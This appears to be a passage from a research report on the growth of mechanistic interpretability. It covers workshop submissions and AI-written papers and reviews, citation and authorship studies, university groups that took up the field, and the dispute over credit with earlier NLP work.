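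AI-generated writing became more common with each edition. In 2026, the amount of text flagged as AI-generated increased from spotlight papers, which were selected for special attention, through the middle tiers to rejected papers. Over 90% of spotlight papers had fewer than a quarter of their chunks flagged. Solo papers and papers by repeat first authors contained more flagged text than average, which suggests that AI tools contributed to the growth in both groups.

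The chairs desk-rejected 59 of the 801 submissions, about 7%, without sending them to reviewers. They screened automatically for abstracts that Pangram scored as heavily AI-generated and for references to papers that do not exist. One of the chairs then checked every flagged paper, and they rejected only those with an incomprehensible abstract or egregious fabricated references. Pangram helped select these papers, so their high Pangram scores are unsurprising, and the result for papers that went through ordinary review is more informative.

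Reviewers used AI as well. The detector classified almost every 2024 review as human-written. In 2026, it flagged at least one chunk in half of the reviews, and it flagged 17% in full. This matters for the quality of selection because AI-generated reviews gave heavily AI-generated papers an average recommendation of 3.82, compared with 3.08 from human-written reviews. The two kinds of review might have covered different papers, so the chairs also compared them on 24 heavily AI-generated papers that had received at least one of each. The AI-generated reviews scored 1.38 points higher on average. The sample is small, but the gap is larger than in the first comparison, so differences between the papers do not seem to have caused it.

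Pangram measures only writing style, so it cannot show who had the idea, ran the experiments or checked the results. A paper would score high if a researcher who is not fluent in English did careful work and had a model write it up, but low if a researcher left the whole project to an agent and rewrote the text by hand. The link between flagged text and rejection could reflect worse research or reviewers' dislike of the prose.

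The chairs did not try to estimate how much of the growth came from AI tools and how much from more people taking up the subject. Submissions had already more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, when agents were less capable, so the tools probably do not account for all of it. AI tools are a more likely reason for the faster growth afterwards, along with the wider eligibility rules. The chairs suggested publishing authors' names on all submissions, including rejected ones, as ICLR does, so that people would think harder about what they submit. Other venues have begun to limit how many papers each author can submit.

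### Places at the 2026 workshop

ICML gave the 2026 workshop space for roughly 200 posters, enough for about 25% of submissions, or 27% of those left after desk rejections. Both figures are within the usual range of acceptance rates at leading conferences, which may explain reports that the workshop had become harder to get into than ICML itself.

Acceptance was easier than those figures imply. When the workshop had no room for a paper that met its standard, the organisers accepted it as a virtual poster. The total acceptance rate was therefore higher than 25%, and the reports are wrong if they refer to acceptance of any kind. Even for places at the Seoul workshop that succeeded Vienna's, a similar percentage would not mean a similar standard. The workshop received many weak papers, which lowered the acceptance rate without making it harder for a good paper to get in.

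Students can list either kind of acceptance on a CV, but those with a virtual poster miss the chance to talk to a few hundred people who work on the same subject.

### Other meetings

Researchers also set up smaller meetings outside the main conferences. University groups around Boston started a regional one, the New England Mechanistic Interpretability (NEMI) workshop, in 2024. The first programme lists 21 posters, and all but one of the presenters gave a university or medical school as an affiliation (NEMI, 2024). The 2025 workshop had 75 posters, on models of proteins and music as well as language (NEMI, 2025). The third, in August 2026, drew over 100 submissions and nearly 300 attendees (Boston University, *BU Hosts The 3rd New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, 2026). Posters and submissions are different units, so these figures don't give a growth rate from 2025 to 2026.

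NEMI's organisers particularly encouraged graduate students at New England universities to submit. In 2025 they allowed three days between the submission deadline and the decisions, which is too short to review 75 papers thoroughly, so a poster there is best understood as a way to get feedback and meet people.

At NeurIPS 2024, the MINT workshop covered interventions on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. Its scope overlapped with mechanistic interpretability but also included efficient ways to customise a model. MINT (2024) limited papers to four pages, asked authors to nominate a reviewer for each paper and gave reviewers two weeks. Like the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, it was non-archival and allowed submissions under review elsewhere.

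In 2025, Rott Shaham, Gandelsman and colleagues organised *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision*, a workshop at the computer vision conference CVPR. In their proposal on the funding website Manifund, they wrote that they knew of no earlier workshop on mechanistic interpretability at a vision conference. Olah and colleagues had started with vision models in 2020. In the organisers' view, researchers had since moved to language models because developers there were more concerned with safety. Vision researchers already had workshops on explainable AI, but the organisers thought these paid little attention to the computation inside models.

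Mechanistic interpretability had only just reached some other fields by 2026. *Tutorial on Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), written for ECIR, a conference on information retrieval (the science behind search engines), introduced the methods to a field where they were still largely unexplored.

BlackboxNLP, the older academic workshop, grew much more slowly. It received 66 submissions in 2023, according to its 2023 organisers, fewer than in its first year. BlackboxNLP (2025) reports 99 for the eighth edition, a rise of 50% in two years. The published volumes show no such increase. *BlackboxNLP*, the ACL Anthology's list of the workshop's proceedings, shows between 29 and 44 papers a year from 2019 to 2025, with the peak in 2021. These volumes understate the growth in academic interest in the internal workings of language models, because much of it was happening at other workshops and because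 they leave out BlackboxNLP's extended abstracts, which rose from 17 to 26 between 2023 and 2025.

The two communities were also mixing more by then. In 2023, BlackboxNLP chose a paper co-written by Neel Nanda for a talk. In the preface to that year's proceedings, the organisers listed mechanistic interpretability fifth among topics in alphabetical order. In 2025 it came first in a list that was no longer alphabetical. The workshop also ran a competition that year to locate circuits in language models, and for 2026 it added a special track on whether interpretability results are reproducible and reliable (BlackboxNLP, 2026).

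Adding up the submissions to all these meetings would count some research more than once. Michael Hanna presented Circuit-Tracer, a software library for finding circuits, at NEMI in August 2025, and it was on the BlackboxNLP programme in November. A study of how language models pick up syntax from context also appeared at both meetings. The rules allowed this, and it made sense for a student to show the same work to two audiences.

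## Who writes the papers and who cites them

Counts of papers and submissions do not show whether new authors worked at universities, AI companies or AI safety organisations. The best evidence on authorship covers AI safety research as a whole. It suggests that most recent growth came from researchers with no visible link to a safety organisation or funder, although a few companies receive far more citations per paper than universities do. Citation evidence on interpretability itself comes mainly from NLP, where many researchers who did not work on interpretability were using its findings by 2024.

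### Affiliations and funders

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* describes how the AI Safety Research Tracker went beyond titles and abstracts for the papers that its model had classed as safety. The team searched each paper's front matter and acknowledgments for names from a list of safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders. A language model then checked every match to separate authors' affiliations from thanks for support and from passing mentions.

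The model also chose a primary organisation for each paper, the one that seemed to have led the work. A company qualified only if its staff led the paper, so a single Google DeepMind co-author among university authors was not enough. A fellowship programme qualified even if it appeared only in the acknowledgments.

By this measure MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, came first with 48 papers. Mila, an academic AI institute in Montreal, had 46 and Google DeepMind had 42. The counting rules helped MATS and Mila. If a PhD student did a project at MATS and thanked the programme in the paper, it could count towards MATS's total even if the first page named only the student's university. The creators admit that they were deliberately lax with non-corporate organisations, which gave Mila some papers that its members had only co-authored or mentored.

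The companies move to the top of the ranking if a paper counts for every institution with an author on it. Google DeepMind has 107 papers by this count, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. Google DeepMind's staff therefore contributed to about 65 papers that the company did not lead.

About 600 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers with retrievable full text had a verified connection to something on the list. The connected share was about 16% in 2026 (150 of 954 papers), compared with about a third from 2019 through 2025 (about 450 of some 1,330, found by subtracting the 2026 figures from the totals). That is a larger drop than the creators suggest when they call the share "slightly shrinking". In 2019 alone, 5 of 9 papers were connected, but nine papers are too few for a useful baseline. About 800 papers in 2026 had no detected connection, almost as many as in the previous seven years together.

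These shares are lower bounds. The search looked only for names on the list, and only in the first-page affiliations and the first part of the acknowledgments, so it would miss a mentor thanked deep in an appendix. The creators estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations. If they missed 10% of the connected papers in 2026, the true share was between 17 and 18%. Organisations missing from the list could raise it further. But the share would have stayed at a third only if about 320 papers in 2026 had a connection and the search missed more than half of them, while missing few in earlier years.

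A paper with no detected connection could have come from a company that was not on the list rather than from a university, and the list included Mila, which is academic. The figures therefore show growth outside the dedicated safety organisations, which is not quite the same as growth in universities. They also cover all safety research, and the creators report no separate figures for interpretability, which could depend on safety organisations more or less than other safety research does.

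Silva describes AI safety as an insular community that developed mainly outside universities. The tracker's results are compatible with that history, because a subject can spread well beyond the people who started it.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers. The next two philanthropic funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute, appear in 10 and 8. Much of this money can go to people with ordinary academic jobs. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) has 12 authors, 11 of them with a university affiliation. Three of those 11 had grants from Coefficient Giving, and one of the three also had money from the US National Science Foundation. A count that sorts papers into "university" and "safety organisation" would have to put such work in both.

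### Companies get more citations per paper

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five AI companies with six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and used keywords and a language model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. This category is much broader than the tracker's safety class and includes work on bias, privacy and policy.

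They split the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company received credit for half the paper and half its citations. By this count, the universities wrote the equivalent of 438 safety and reliability papers and the companies wrote 255. Google DeepMind still published more of these papers than any single university in the sample.

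The gap in citations runs the other way. These are the figures for all the generative AI papers:

| Institution | Papers | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 64 | 278 |
| Meta | 64 | 196 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 131 |
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 32 |
| University of Washington | 433 | 30 |
| Stanford | 828 | 24 |
| UC Berkeley | 421 | 23 |
| MIT | 607 | 20 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 878 | 19 |
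| New York University | 411 | 17 |
| All five companies | 1,527 | 78 |
| All six universities | 3,578 | 22 |

Among safety and reliability papers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more total citations than any of the universities. Topic choice does not seem to explain the companies' advantage. Strauss and colleagues found that, after allowing for topic, a company paper had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most cited 1%.

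Even so, some companies have a larger advantage than others, and Microsoft did barely better than the University of Washington. A single paper can also change an average greatly. The data leave out the about 13,000 citations to OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions. Including them would raise OpenAI's average from 278 to more than 470.

Citations also don't show who had an idea first. Strauss and colleagues note that academics often establish the basic concepts that company researchers then refine and apply.

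### Why average citations mislead

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project that tracks research worldwide, has compared citations for AI safety research as a whole with those for AI research in general. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* covers about 30,000 safety articles published between 2017 and 2022. They averaged 33 citations each, while AI articles in general averaged 16. In ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covers 2018 to 2023, the averages were 28 for safety articles and 16 for AI articles in general.

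ETO deliberately defined safety very broadly, which is one reason to doubt that a researcher who moves into safety can expect about twice as many citations. The prominent clusters in its data included algorithmic fairness, gender bias, data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from) and explainable machine learning. Articles on mechanistic interpretability would be a tiny part of this collection.

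The other reason is that a small number of articles receive most of the citations. ETO has since published figures for 2019 to 2024 that make it possible to see how small. Articles with an American author averaged 48.1 citations, and there were 11,829 of them. Of these, 1,643 were among the most cited 10% of safety articles for their year, and they averaged 235.3. The average for the others is therefore

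(11,829 × 48.1 − 1,643 × 235.3) ÷ (11,829 − 1,643) ≈ 18

About two thirds of the citations went to 14% of the articles. At Carnegie Mellon, the same calculation lowers the average from 90 to about 24. The figure of 16 for AI articles in general must also include some very highly cited work, so it should not be compared with the 18. A fair comparison would need medians, or another measure that a few famous papers cannot dominate.

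ETO's figures are more useful for showing where safety research, broadly defined, takes place. Carnegie Mellon published the most articles (646), followed by Tsinghua University (588) and the Chinese Academy of Sciences (494). Only two of the ten most productive organisations were companies. Carnegie Mellon's articles averaged 90 citations, compared with 71 for Meta, 59 for Amazon and 45 for IBM. The large advantage that Strauss and colleagues found for companies may therefore be specific to generative AI, where a few developers produced the models and training methods that others used.

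### Citations to interpretability within NLP

In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) directly studied the influence of interpretability research. They were responding to the common criticism that it offers little anyone can act on and so has little effect on how people build language systems. Their subject was "interpretability and analysis" in NLP, which they defined as any work that aims to understand more deeply how NLP models, methods or systems behave or work internally. This includes mechanistic interpretability, but also studies that only test a model's behaviour.

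"From Insights to Actions" (2024) builds a citation network from every paper published at ACL and EMNLP from 2018 to 2023, 477 of which were on interpretability and analysis. The network also includes every paper that these conference papers cited or were cited by, for a total of 185,384 papers. Conference records showed the track of each ACL and EMNLP paper. A classifier predicted the track of the others from their titles and abstracts, and in two checks it correctly distinguished interpretability from other subjects 78% and 88% of the time.

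To compare tracks, Mosbach and colleagues used the citation success index, which avoids the problem with averages. For two groups of papers A and B from the same year, it is

CSI(A, B) = probability that a random paper from A has more citations than a random paper from B

A win in a comparison counts the same whether the paper has 10,000 citations or 100, so a few famous papers cannot produce a high score. Interpretability papers scored 57.1% against machine translation papers from 2023, a real but modest advantage, since 50% would mean no difference. Only the tracks on ethics and on large language models scored higher that year.

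Most citations to interpretability papers came from papers on other subjects, especially efficient methods, machine learning and large language models, so interpretability researchers were not mostly citing each other. Other tracks also received many of their citations from outside. These results depend on subject labels assigned by a classifier, which may be wrong.

A third measure, betweenness centrality, is how often a paper lies on the shortest chain of citations between two other papers. A high score means the paper connects areas of research that would otherwise be further apart. The median interpretability paper scored higher than the median paper in every other track except large language models.

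These measures can't distinguish a paper that changed someone's research from one they only mentioned in an introduction. The study therefore looked at 456 papers from outside the subfield that, according to Semantic Scholar, drew heavily on one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. More than a third of them proposed a new method. For example, some researchers developed ways to reduce bias in models by building on datasets for measuring stereotypes, which count as analysis under the broad definition.

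Interpretability research had less influence on the most-cited NLP papers. Of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability, 28 were not strongly influenced by any interpretability paper. The authors concluded that researchers doing such work acknowledge interpretability findings, but that these findings probably don't drive the work.

### What NLP researchers thought of it

Between March and June 2024, Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people in NLP, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. The researchers asked how often respondents used ideas from the subfield, how these ideas affected their work, how important interpretability research was for NLP and what it lacked.

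The typical respondent outside the subfield used its concepts "sometimes", and the typical insider "often". Both groups reported several kinds of influence:

| Effect of interpretability research | Work on it | Do not work on it |
|---|---|---|
| Gives them research ideas | 91% | 60% |
| Changes their view of what models can and cannot do | 77% | 65% |
| Helps them explain their own results | 64% | 59% |

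Nine respondents said that interpretability research did not affect their work. Nearly all (133 of 138) considered it important, most often for understanding the limits and capabilities of models. Half said it was important for improving those capabilities. Respondents mostly agreed that NLP would have progressed more slowly over the previous five years without interpretability research, but not that progress would have been impossible.

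For research on bias, 72% called interpretability very important, and 63% said the same for research on reasoning. For engineering large language models, 31% called it unimportant. Mechanistic researchers who hoped to influence how companies build their models would have found that 31% the hardest to convince.

People who worked on interpretability, or read a lot of it, rated its contribution to progress lower than others did. This may be because they know the subfield better. The authors suggest that specialists may instead judge it by its average paper, while outsiders judge it by the few well-known papers that reach them.

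When asked what was missing, a quarter of those who answered wanted a more unified picture instead of separate findings about particular models. The next most common complaints were that the research was not useful in practice, did not improve models and did not lead to clear actions. One in ten mentioned the lack of agreement on which methods are reliable. Others wanted studies with real users and more collaboration with other disciplines. The few who thought the research unimportant made much the same complaints as its supporters, but added that its results did not scale up or affect the most capable models.

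Some respondents objected to judging interpretability by its usefulness at all. "It's cool! That's enough for me," one wrote.

The survey probably overstates the subfield's popularity, because people who care about interpretability were more likely to fill it in. The researchers tried to limit this bias by advertising on general NLP mailing lists as well as through their own contacts. About 41% of respondents were PhD students and only five were full professors, so the results are weak evidence of what senior academics thought. One respondent pointed out that the survey had no question about whether interpretability was a better use of time than other research.

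The citation analysis has a bigger gap. It started from papers at two NLP conferences and left out BlackboxNLP, the general machine learning conferences, internet forums and Anthropic's website, where mechanistic researchers published most of their work. A few of their ideas still appeared among the influential ones, including the "residual stream", Elhage and colleagues' term for the list of activations that each layer updates. But the study mainly shows that an older academic tradition had an audience in NLP by early 2024, before most of the growth in mechanistic papers at the main conferences.

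### Evidence since 2024

No later study has repeated this citation analysis for mechanistic interpretability at the machine learning conferences. The closest follow-up is the 2026 paper by Orgad and colleagues, including Mosbach and Mor Geva, the senior author of the 2024 study. They now put more weight on the 2024 study's negative findings. They write that other researchers cite interpretability papers mostly for concepts, and that few citations credit those papers with changing how someone trained, designed or evaluated a model.

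Their new evidence comes from an ICML 2025 workshop on making interpretability actionable. For 21.8% of the submissions, at least one reviewer wrote that the work was not actionable enough. This figure is hard to interpret because one dissatisfied reviewer was enough for a submission to count, and the workshop's theme encouraged reviewers to look for the problem but should also have attracted authors who had tried to avoid it.

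Orgad and colleagues point to several cases in which interpretability has influenced work outside the field. In one, Gu and Dao drew on the discovery of induction heads when deciding how Mamba, their alternative to the transformer, should select information from earlier in a text. Results in steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations, have been less encouraging. AxBench, a 2025 set of tests, showed that better prompts or further training often outperformed interpretability methods.

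Researchers also show little sign of having taken up the request for studies with people. For their position paper, *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026), Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 108 interpretability and explainability papers from ACL 2025 and 79 from CVPR 2025. Most proposed new methods, and relatively few tested whether their explanations helped anyone.

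## How university groups took up the subject

Some university groups had studied the insides of neural networks for years and gradually adopted the label "mechanistic interpretability". One well-known group moved into the field from physics. Other academics joined projects with safety organisations and independent researchers, and departments later hired faculty who worked mainly on interpretability.

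Successful groups leave the best records, so these histories are a biased sample. A professor who tried the subject in 2023 and gave it up after two rejected papers probably left no web page about it. The histories can show how a group could take up the subject, but not how often such attempts succeeded.

### Groups that already studied model internals

David Bau worked as a software engineer for more than 20 years, mostly at Microsoft and Google, before starting a PhD at MIT in 2015. His PhD was about neural networks that classify or generate images. According to their MIT project page, Bau and his colleagues measured what individual neurons did by changing them directly and observing the effect. In 2020 they reported that an image classifier depended on a small set of neurons to recognise each class. Mechanistic interpretability researchers use the same kind of intervention, but Bau's thesis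 called the work "dissection".

Bau became an assistant professor at Northeastern University in Boston in 2022, after a postdoc in Martin Wattenberg's lab at Harvard. Bau's CV lists no paper before that year on how a text-generating model works internally. The first such paper came from a project with Kevin Meng, an undergraduate Bau supervised.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where a language model stores a fact, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. They ran the model three times on the same prompt:

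1. In a clean run, the model completed "The Space Needle is in downtown" while they recorded all its activations.
2. In a corrupted run, they added random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle", so the model would probably get the city wrong.
3. In a restoration run, they kept the noise but put back one recorded activation.

The importance of each activation is then

indirect effect = P(correct answer, with noise and one activation restored) − P(correct answer, with noise)

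They averaged this over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points, nearly half. At that token, restoring the output of a feed-forward layer (which processes each token separately) recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the output of an attention layer recovered only 1.6.

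Meng and colleagues then tried to change a fact. They treated the weight matrix W of one feed-forward layer as a memory that takes in a key (the subject) and returns a value (what the model knows about it). To move the Space Needle to Paris, they worked out its key k* and a value v* that would lead the model to answer "Paris". They replaced W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

where C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary Wikipedia text, and Λ is a list of numbers chosen so that Ŵk* = v*. Of all the matrices that return the new value, this one disturbs the other stored pairs least. Bau had used the same idea in 2020 to rewrite rules inside an image generator, so the method came directly from the earlier work on vision.

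On a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, but ordinary further training achieved 99.6%. With harder false statements, the edit carried over to rewordings and left unrelated facts alone, while rival methods managed only one or the other. A successful edit doesn't prove that the edited layer held the original fact. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a fact equally well.

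All four authors worked or studied at universities: two at MIT, Bau at Northeastern and Yonatan Belinkov at the Technion in Israel. Belinkov came from the NLP tradition. In an early paper, from 2017, he studied what translation networks learn about the forms of words, and he completed his PhD thesis at MIT in 2018. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite that thesis as an example of NLP researchers using "mechanisms" for a model's internal algorithms, two years before Olah's term "mechanistic interpretability" appeared in public.

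Belinkov's students continued in this direction. Technion's *PhD and MSc Theses* lists a 2022 thesis on the importance of individual neurons in language models and a 2024 thesis on how information about meaning flows through transformers. Belinkov's descriptions of the research changed more than its subject did. An older Technion profile describes the focus as the interpretability and robustness of "neural network models of human language". A later one, for the Israel Young Academy, describes it as "interpreting the internal mechanisms of AI models" and adds safety and control. Neither profile uses the phrase "mechanistic interpretability".

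Martin Wattenberg's background was in data visualisation. Harvard's engineering school announced in *Trailblazing visualization experts to join Harvard faculty* (November 2020) that it was hiring Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, who together led a Google team on designing AI around people and planned to keep advising it. Their Harvard lab's best-known paper on model internals is *Emergent World Representations*, by Kenneth Li, Bau and others, which was an oral presentation at ICLR 2023. Li and colleagues trained a network on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. They used probes, the favourite method in NLP, to recover the state of the board from the network's activations, then altered that internal board and saw the predicted moves change to match. Wattenberg's biography at the Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard research centre on technology and society, describes the aim as making AI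 accessible and "reflective of human values" and does not mention interpretability.

### A physics group at MIT

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, began studying neural networks out of concern about advanced AI. Tegmark co-founded the non-profit Future of Life Institute and wrote in a profile for it, *Max Tegmark*, that only a proof could justify trusting a superintelligence. Tegmark's group therefore used tools from physics and information theory to turn opaque networks into more understandable systems, for example by automatically finding formulas and hidden symmetries.

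The Tegmark AI Safety Group now says its main focus is mechanistic interpretability. Its most ambitious goal is to extract the knowledge and algorithms a network has learned and rebuild them in a form that allows formal verification, meaning a mathematical proof that the system will behave as intended.

*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark), a spotlight paper at ICLR 2023, is a representative early paper on "grokking", in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new examples right. The group explained the delay by the overall size of the network's weights. By controlling that size, they could produce the delay on a wide range of tasks and shorten it on arithmetic. Like a physical law, the explanation relates two measurable quantities, and it does not identify the algorithm inside the network.

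Later work came closer to what most people mean by mechanistic interpretability. The ML Anthology catalogue lists 2025 papers from the group at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, including one on the geometry of features in language models and one on sparse autoencoders. Subhash Kantamneni's MIT thesis, *Towards AI Safety via Interpretability and Oversight*, which Tegmark supervised, presents mechanistic interpretability as a way to advance AI safety.

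These groups have closely connected histories. Bau and Belinkov both took PhDs at MIT and held postdocs at Harvard, Bau's with Wattenberg. Tegmark opened the first meeting of NEMI, the Boston workshop, in August 2024. Wattenberg gave a keynote, and Bau chaired a panel that included Wattenberg and Belinkov. Harvard, MIT, Northeastern and the Technion supplied 17 of the 21 posters. A regional meeting naturally draws local people, but the overlap shows that the subject took hold in one well-connected academic network, so the four groups did not decide independently to enter the field. Similar professors elsewhere may have had a harder time.

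### Projects with safety organisations and independent researchers

Saphra and Wiegreffe cite two papers as examples of the mechanistic community starting to publish at academic conferences. Both appeared at ICLR 2023, and Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at UC Berkeley, was the last author of each.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, completes a sentence that introduces Mary and John and ends with "John gave a drink to". The answer should be "Mary", the indirect object. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The team traced the behaviour to 26 heads, which carry out three main steps:

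1. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. A few of these are induction heads, doing a different job from their usual one of continuing a repeated pattern.
2. Other heads use that signal to keep later heads from attending to "John".
3. The later heads, which the team called name movers, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The team found the heads by working backwards from the answer. They ran the model on one sentence but replaced one head's signal with the signal it produced on a sentence containing three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" dropped sharply, that head's signal mattered. They called this path patching because it changes only the chosen route between two parts of the network and leaves the head's other effects alone.

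When the team switched off the name movers, other heads took over their function. A head can therefore matter in normal use even if removing it has little effect, which is a problem for any method that relies on switching off components. The circuit also failed the most demanding of the team's own tests, so the explanation was incomplete. Even so, it gave other researchers a well-mapped example to test their methods on. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still used the same model and task, partly because its results could be compared with others' findings about the circuit.

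Four of the five authors worked at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation. The fifth, Steinhardt, had posts at both Redwood and Berkeley.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied the same phenomenon as Tegmark's group, but looked for the algorithm a network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers on a clock with 113 positions, where 112 + 3 gives 2, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

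The trained network turned out to treat numbers as angles. Its score for each possible answer c to the sum a + b is close to

score(c) ≈ Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where k takes five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and the αₖ are fixed weights. Every cosine in the sum reaches its peak when c is the correct answer. For other values of c the five waves disagree and partly cancel out.

This formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. The error on unseen pairs fell when the researchers replaced the network's output with the formula. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. Few claims about the inside of a neural network have been supported so thoroughly, though the network was tiny and its task had an exact mathematical answer.

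Because the researchers knew the algorithm, they could follow its development during training. They measured the network's error with only the five frequencies left in, and again with only those frequencies taken out. Both measures changed smoothly well before accuracy jumped. The network had been building the general method gradually, and the jump came when training removed the memorised answers.

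The grokking study had five authors. Nanda and two others were independent researchers, and Steinhardt and Lawrence Chan were at Berkeley. University researchers wrote the fact-editing paper by themselves, while the indirect-object study had one university author, who also worked at Redwood.

The groups collaborated much more in the next few years. *Sparse Feature Circuits*, an oral presentation at ICLR 2025, had Bau and Belinkov among its authors, along with Eric Michaud from Tegmark's group. Its first author, Samuel Marks, was a postdoc with Bau and later joined Anthropic. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, published in a journal the same year, had 29 authors from companies, non-profits and universities, including Bau, Tegmark, Wattenberg and Nanda.

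### New faculty and university courses

By the mid-2020s, some universities had new professors who mainly studied interpretability. The news site Transformer, in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, describes Naomi Saphra as an interpretability researcher at Harvard's Kempner Institute and an incoming professor at Boston University. Saphra studies how language models change during training. One representative paper, *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Saphra and colleagues, ICLR 2024), is about abrupt changes as models learn syntax.

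Aaron Mueller, another of Bau's former postdocs, had already planned to open a lab at Boston University in autumn 2025, and announced this when recruiting its first PhD students. Mueller was first author of a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability methods presented at ICML 2025.

In Israel, Bar-Ilan University hired Yanai Elazar as an assistant professor working on interpretability, data attribution (tracing a model's behaviour to its training data) and evaluation. In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar and colleagues removed a grammatical property from a language model's activations to test whether the model used it. Saphra, Mueller and Elazar all came from NLP, so in these cases universities hired people from an established academic field rather than people known mainly for forum posts.

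Universities then began to teach the subject. The Stanford course that began in spring 2026 received more than 200 applications, far more than its instructors expected, and they had to cap the class because they lacked staff, mentors and computing power. One instructor and the course manager worked at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Goodfire staff had also given three guest lectures in Surya Ganguli's interpretability course at Stanford the previous autumn. Guest speakers in the new course included Bau, Saphra and Nanda.

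In a 2026 course at Northeastern University, Bau put PhD students from other subjects in teams with computer scientists and a mentor from the lab, and asked each team to aim for a paper at NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML. The reading list included the fact-editing, indirect-object and grokking papers, as well as NLP research on the pitfalls of probing. Byron Wallace's 2026 seminar *Actionable Interpretability*, also at Northeastern, covered mostly mechanistic methods and then what people can do with explanations.

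The University of Amsterdam's *Mechanistic interpretability for uncovering world models* (2025) was a practical course for master's students in logic. They spent the first week on lectures and foundational papers, then worked in groups to apply existing software to a model. At UC Berkeley, *AI Interpretability* (2026) was a graduate reading group that ended with a discussion of what role interpretability should play in reducing risks from AI.

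Most of these courses began after the main growth in papers, so they probably did little to cause it. They let students learn the subject for credit from teachers who treated the NLP and mechanistic traditions as one body of knowledge.

### The dispute over credit

Relations between the two traditions had been worse a few years earlier. Saphra and Wiegreffe collected public complaints by NLP researchers that newcomers were presenting old ideas as discoveries. In 2023 Belinkov criticised a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others on reading and controlling a model's representations. Belinkov wrote that the paper ignored about five years of research, including direct precedents and better methods for comparison. Jacob Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again".

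Some of the anger was about AI safety newcomers in general. Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided", according to Transformer.

The critics had a good case on methods. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, traces probing to NLP papers from 2015 onwards and ranks it among the most widely used mechanistic tools. NLP researchers had also linked individual neurons to sentiment and syntax by 2019, and had worked on sparse representations since 2018. They had debated whether a probe's results meant anything without an intervention to confirm them, and mechanistic researchers later had the same debate about sparse autoencoders. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that newcomers who began with work from 2021 would miss all of this.

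Defenders of the newcomers answered that their aim was different. As Kowalska and Kwaśnicka summarise the argument, detailed mechanistic explanations gave deeper insight into a model's behaviour than earlier work had. Nanda put more weight on style in a 2022 guide, and described the field as distinct in its culture and "research taste". That description is hard to test and gives an outsider little help in deciding which papers belong. In 2024 Andreas suggested that the difference was "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network".

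The newcomers' results are a better defence of their work than arguments about its style. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that the work on induction heads went further than earlier studies of attention, which had described heads one at a time, because it explained how pairs of heads work together. Wang and colleagues extended this approach to a whole behaviour with their indirect-object circuit, which involved 26 heads. They presented path patching as a generalisation of a method that Vig and colleagues had applied to language models in 2020, and Meng and colleagues cited the same study for causal tracing. The newcomers seem to have invented fewer tools than some of them thought, but they used the tools they had to attempt much more complete explanations.

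People worked together despite the dispute. dblp, a bibliography of computer science, lists Belinkov and Nanda as co-authors on a 2024 paper about neurons that regulate a language model's confidence.

### Why older groups embraced the label

By 2024 many NLP researchers were calling their work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this mainly to incentives: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients." They also mention free pizza, since student societies at elite universities discuss AI risk over meals. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, had given millions of dollars for mechanistic research. The name also brought attention, which many NLP researchers had struggled to get for this kind of work before ACL gave it a track.

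The evidence is strongest for student demand. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, as observing that incoming PhD students were most excited about mechanistic interpretability. Saphra told Transformer that safety was a "super, super hot topic" and that academia was "not hurting for students". The applications to Stanford's course fit this, although students at a university surrounded by AI companies may not be typical.

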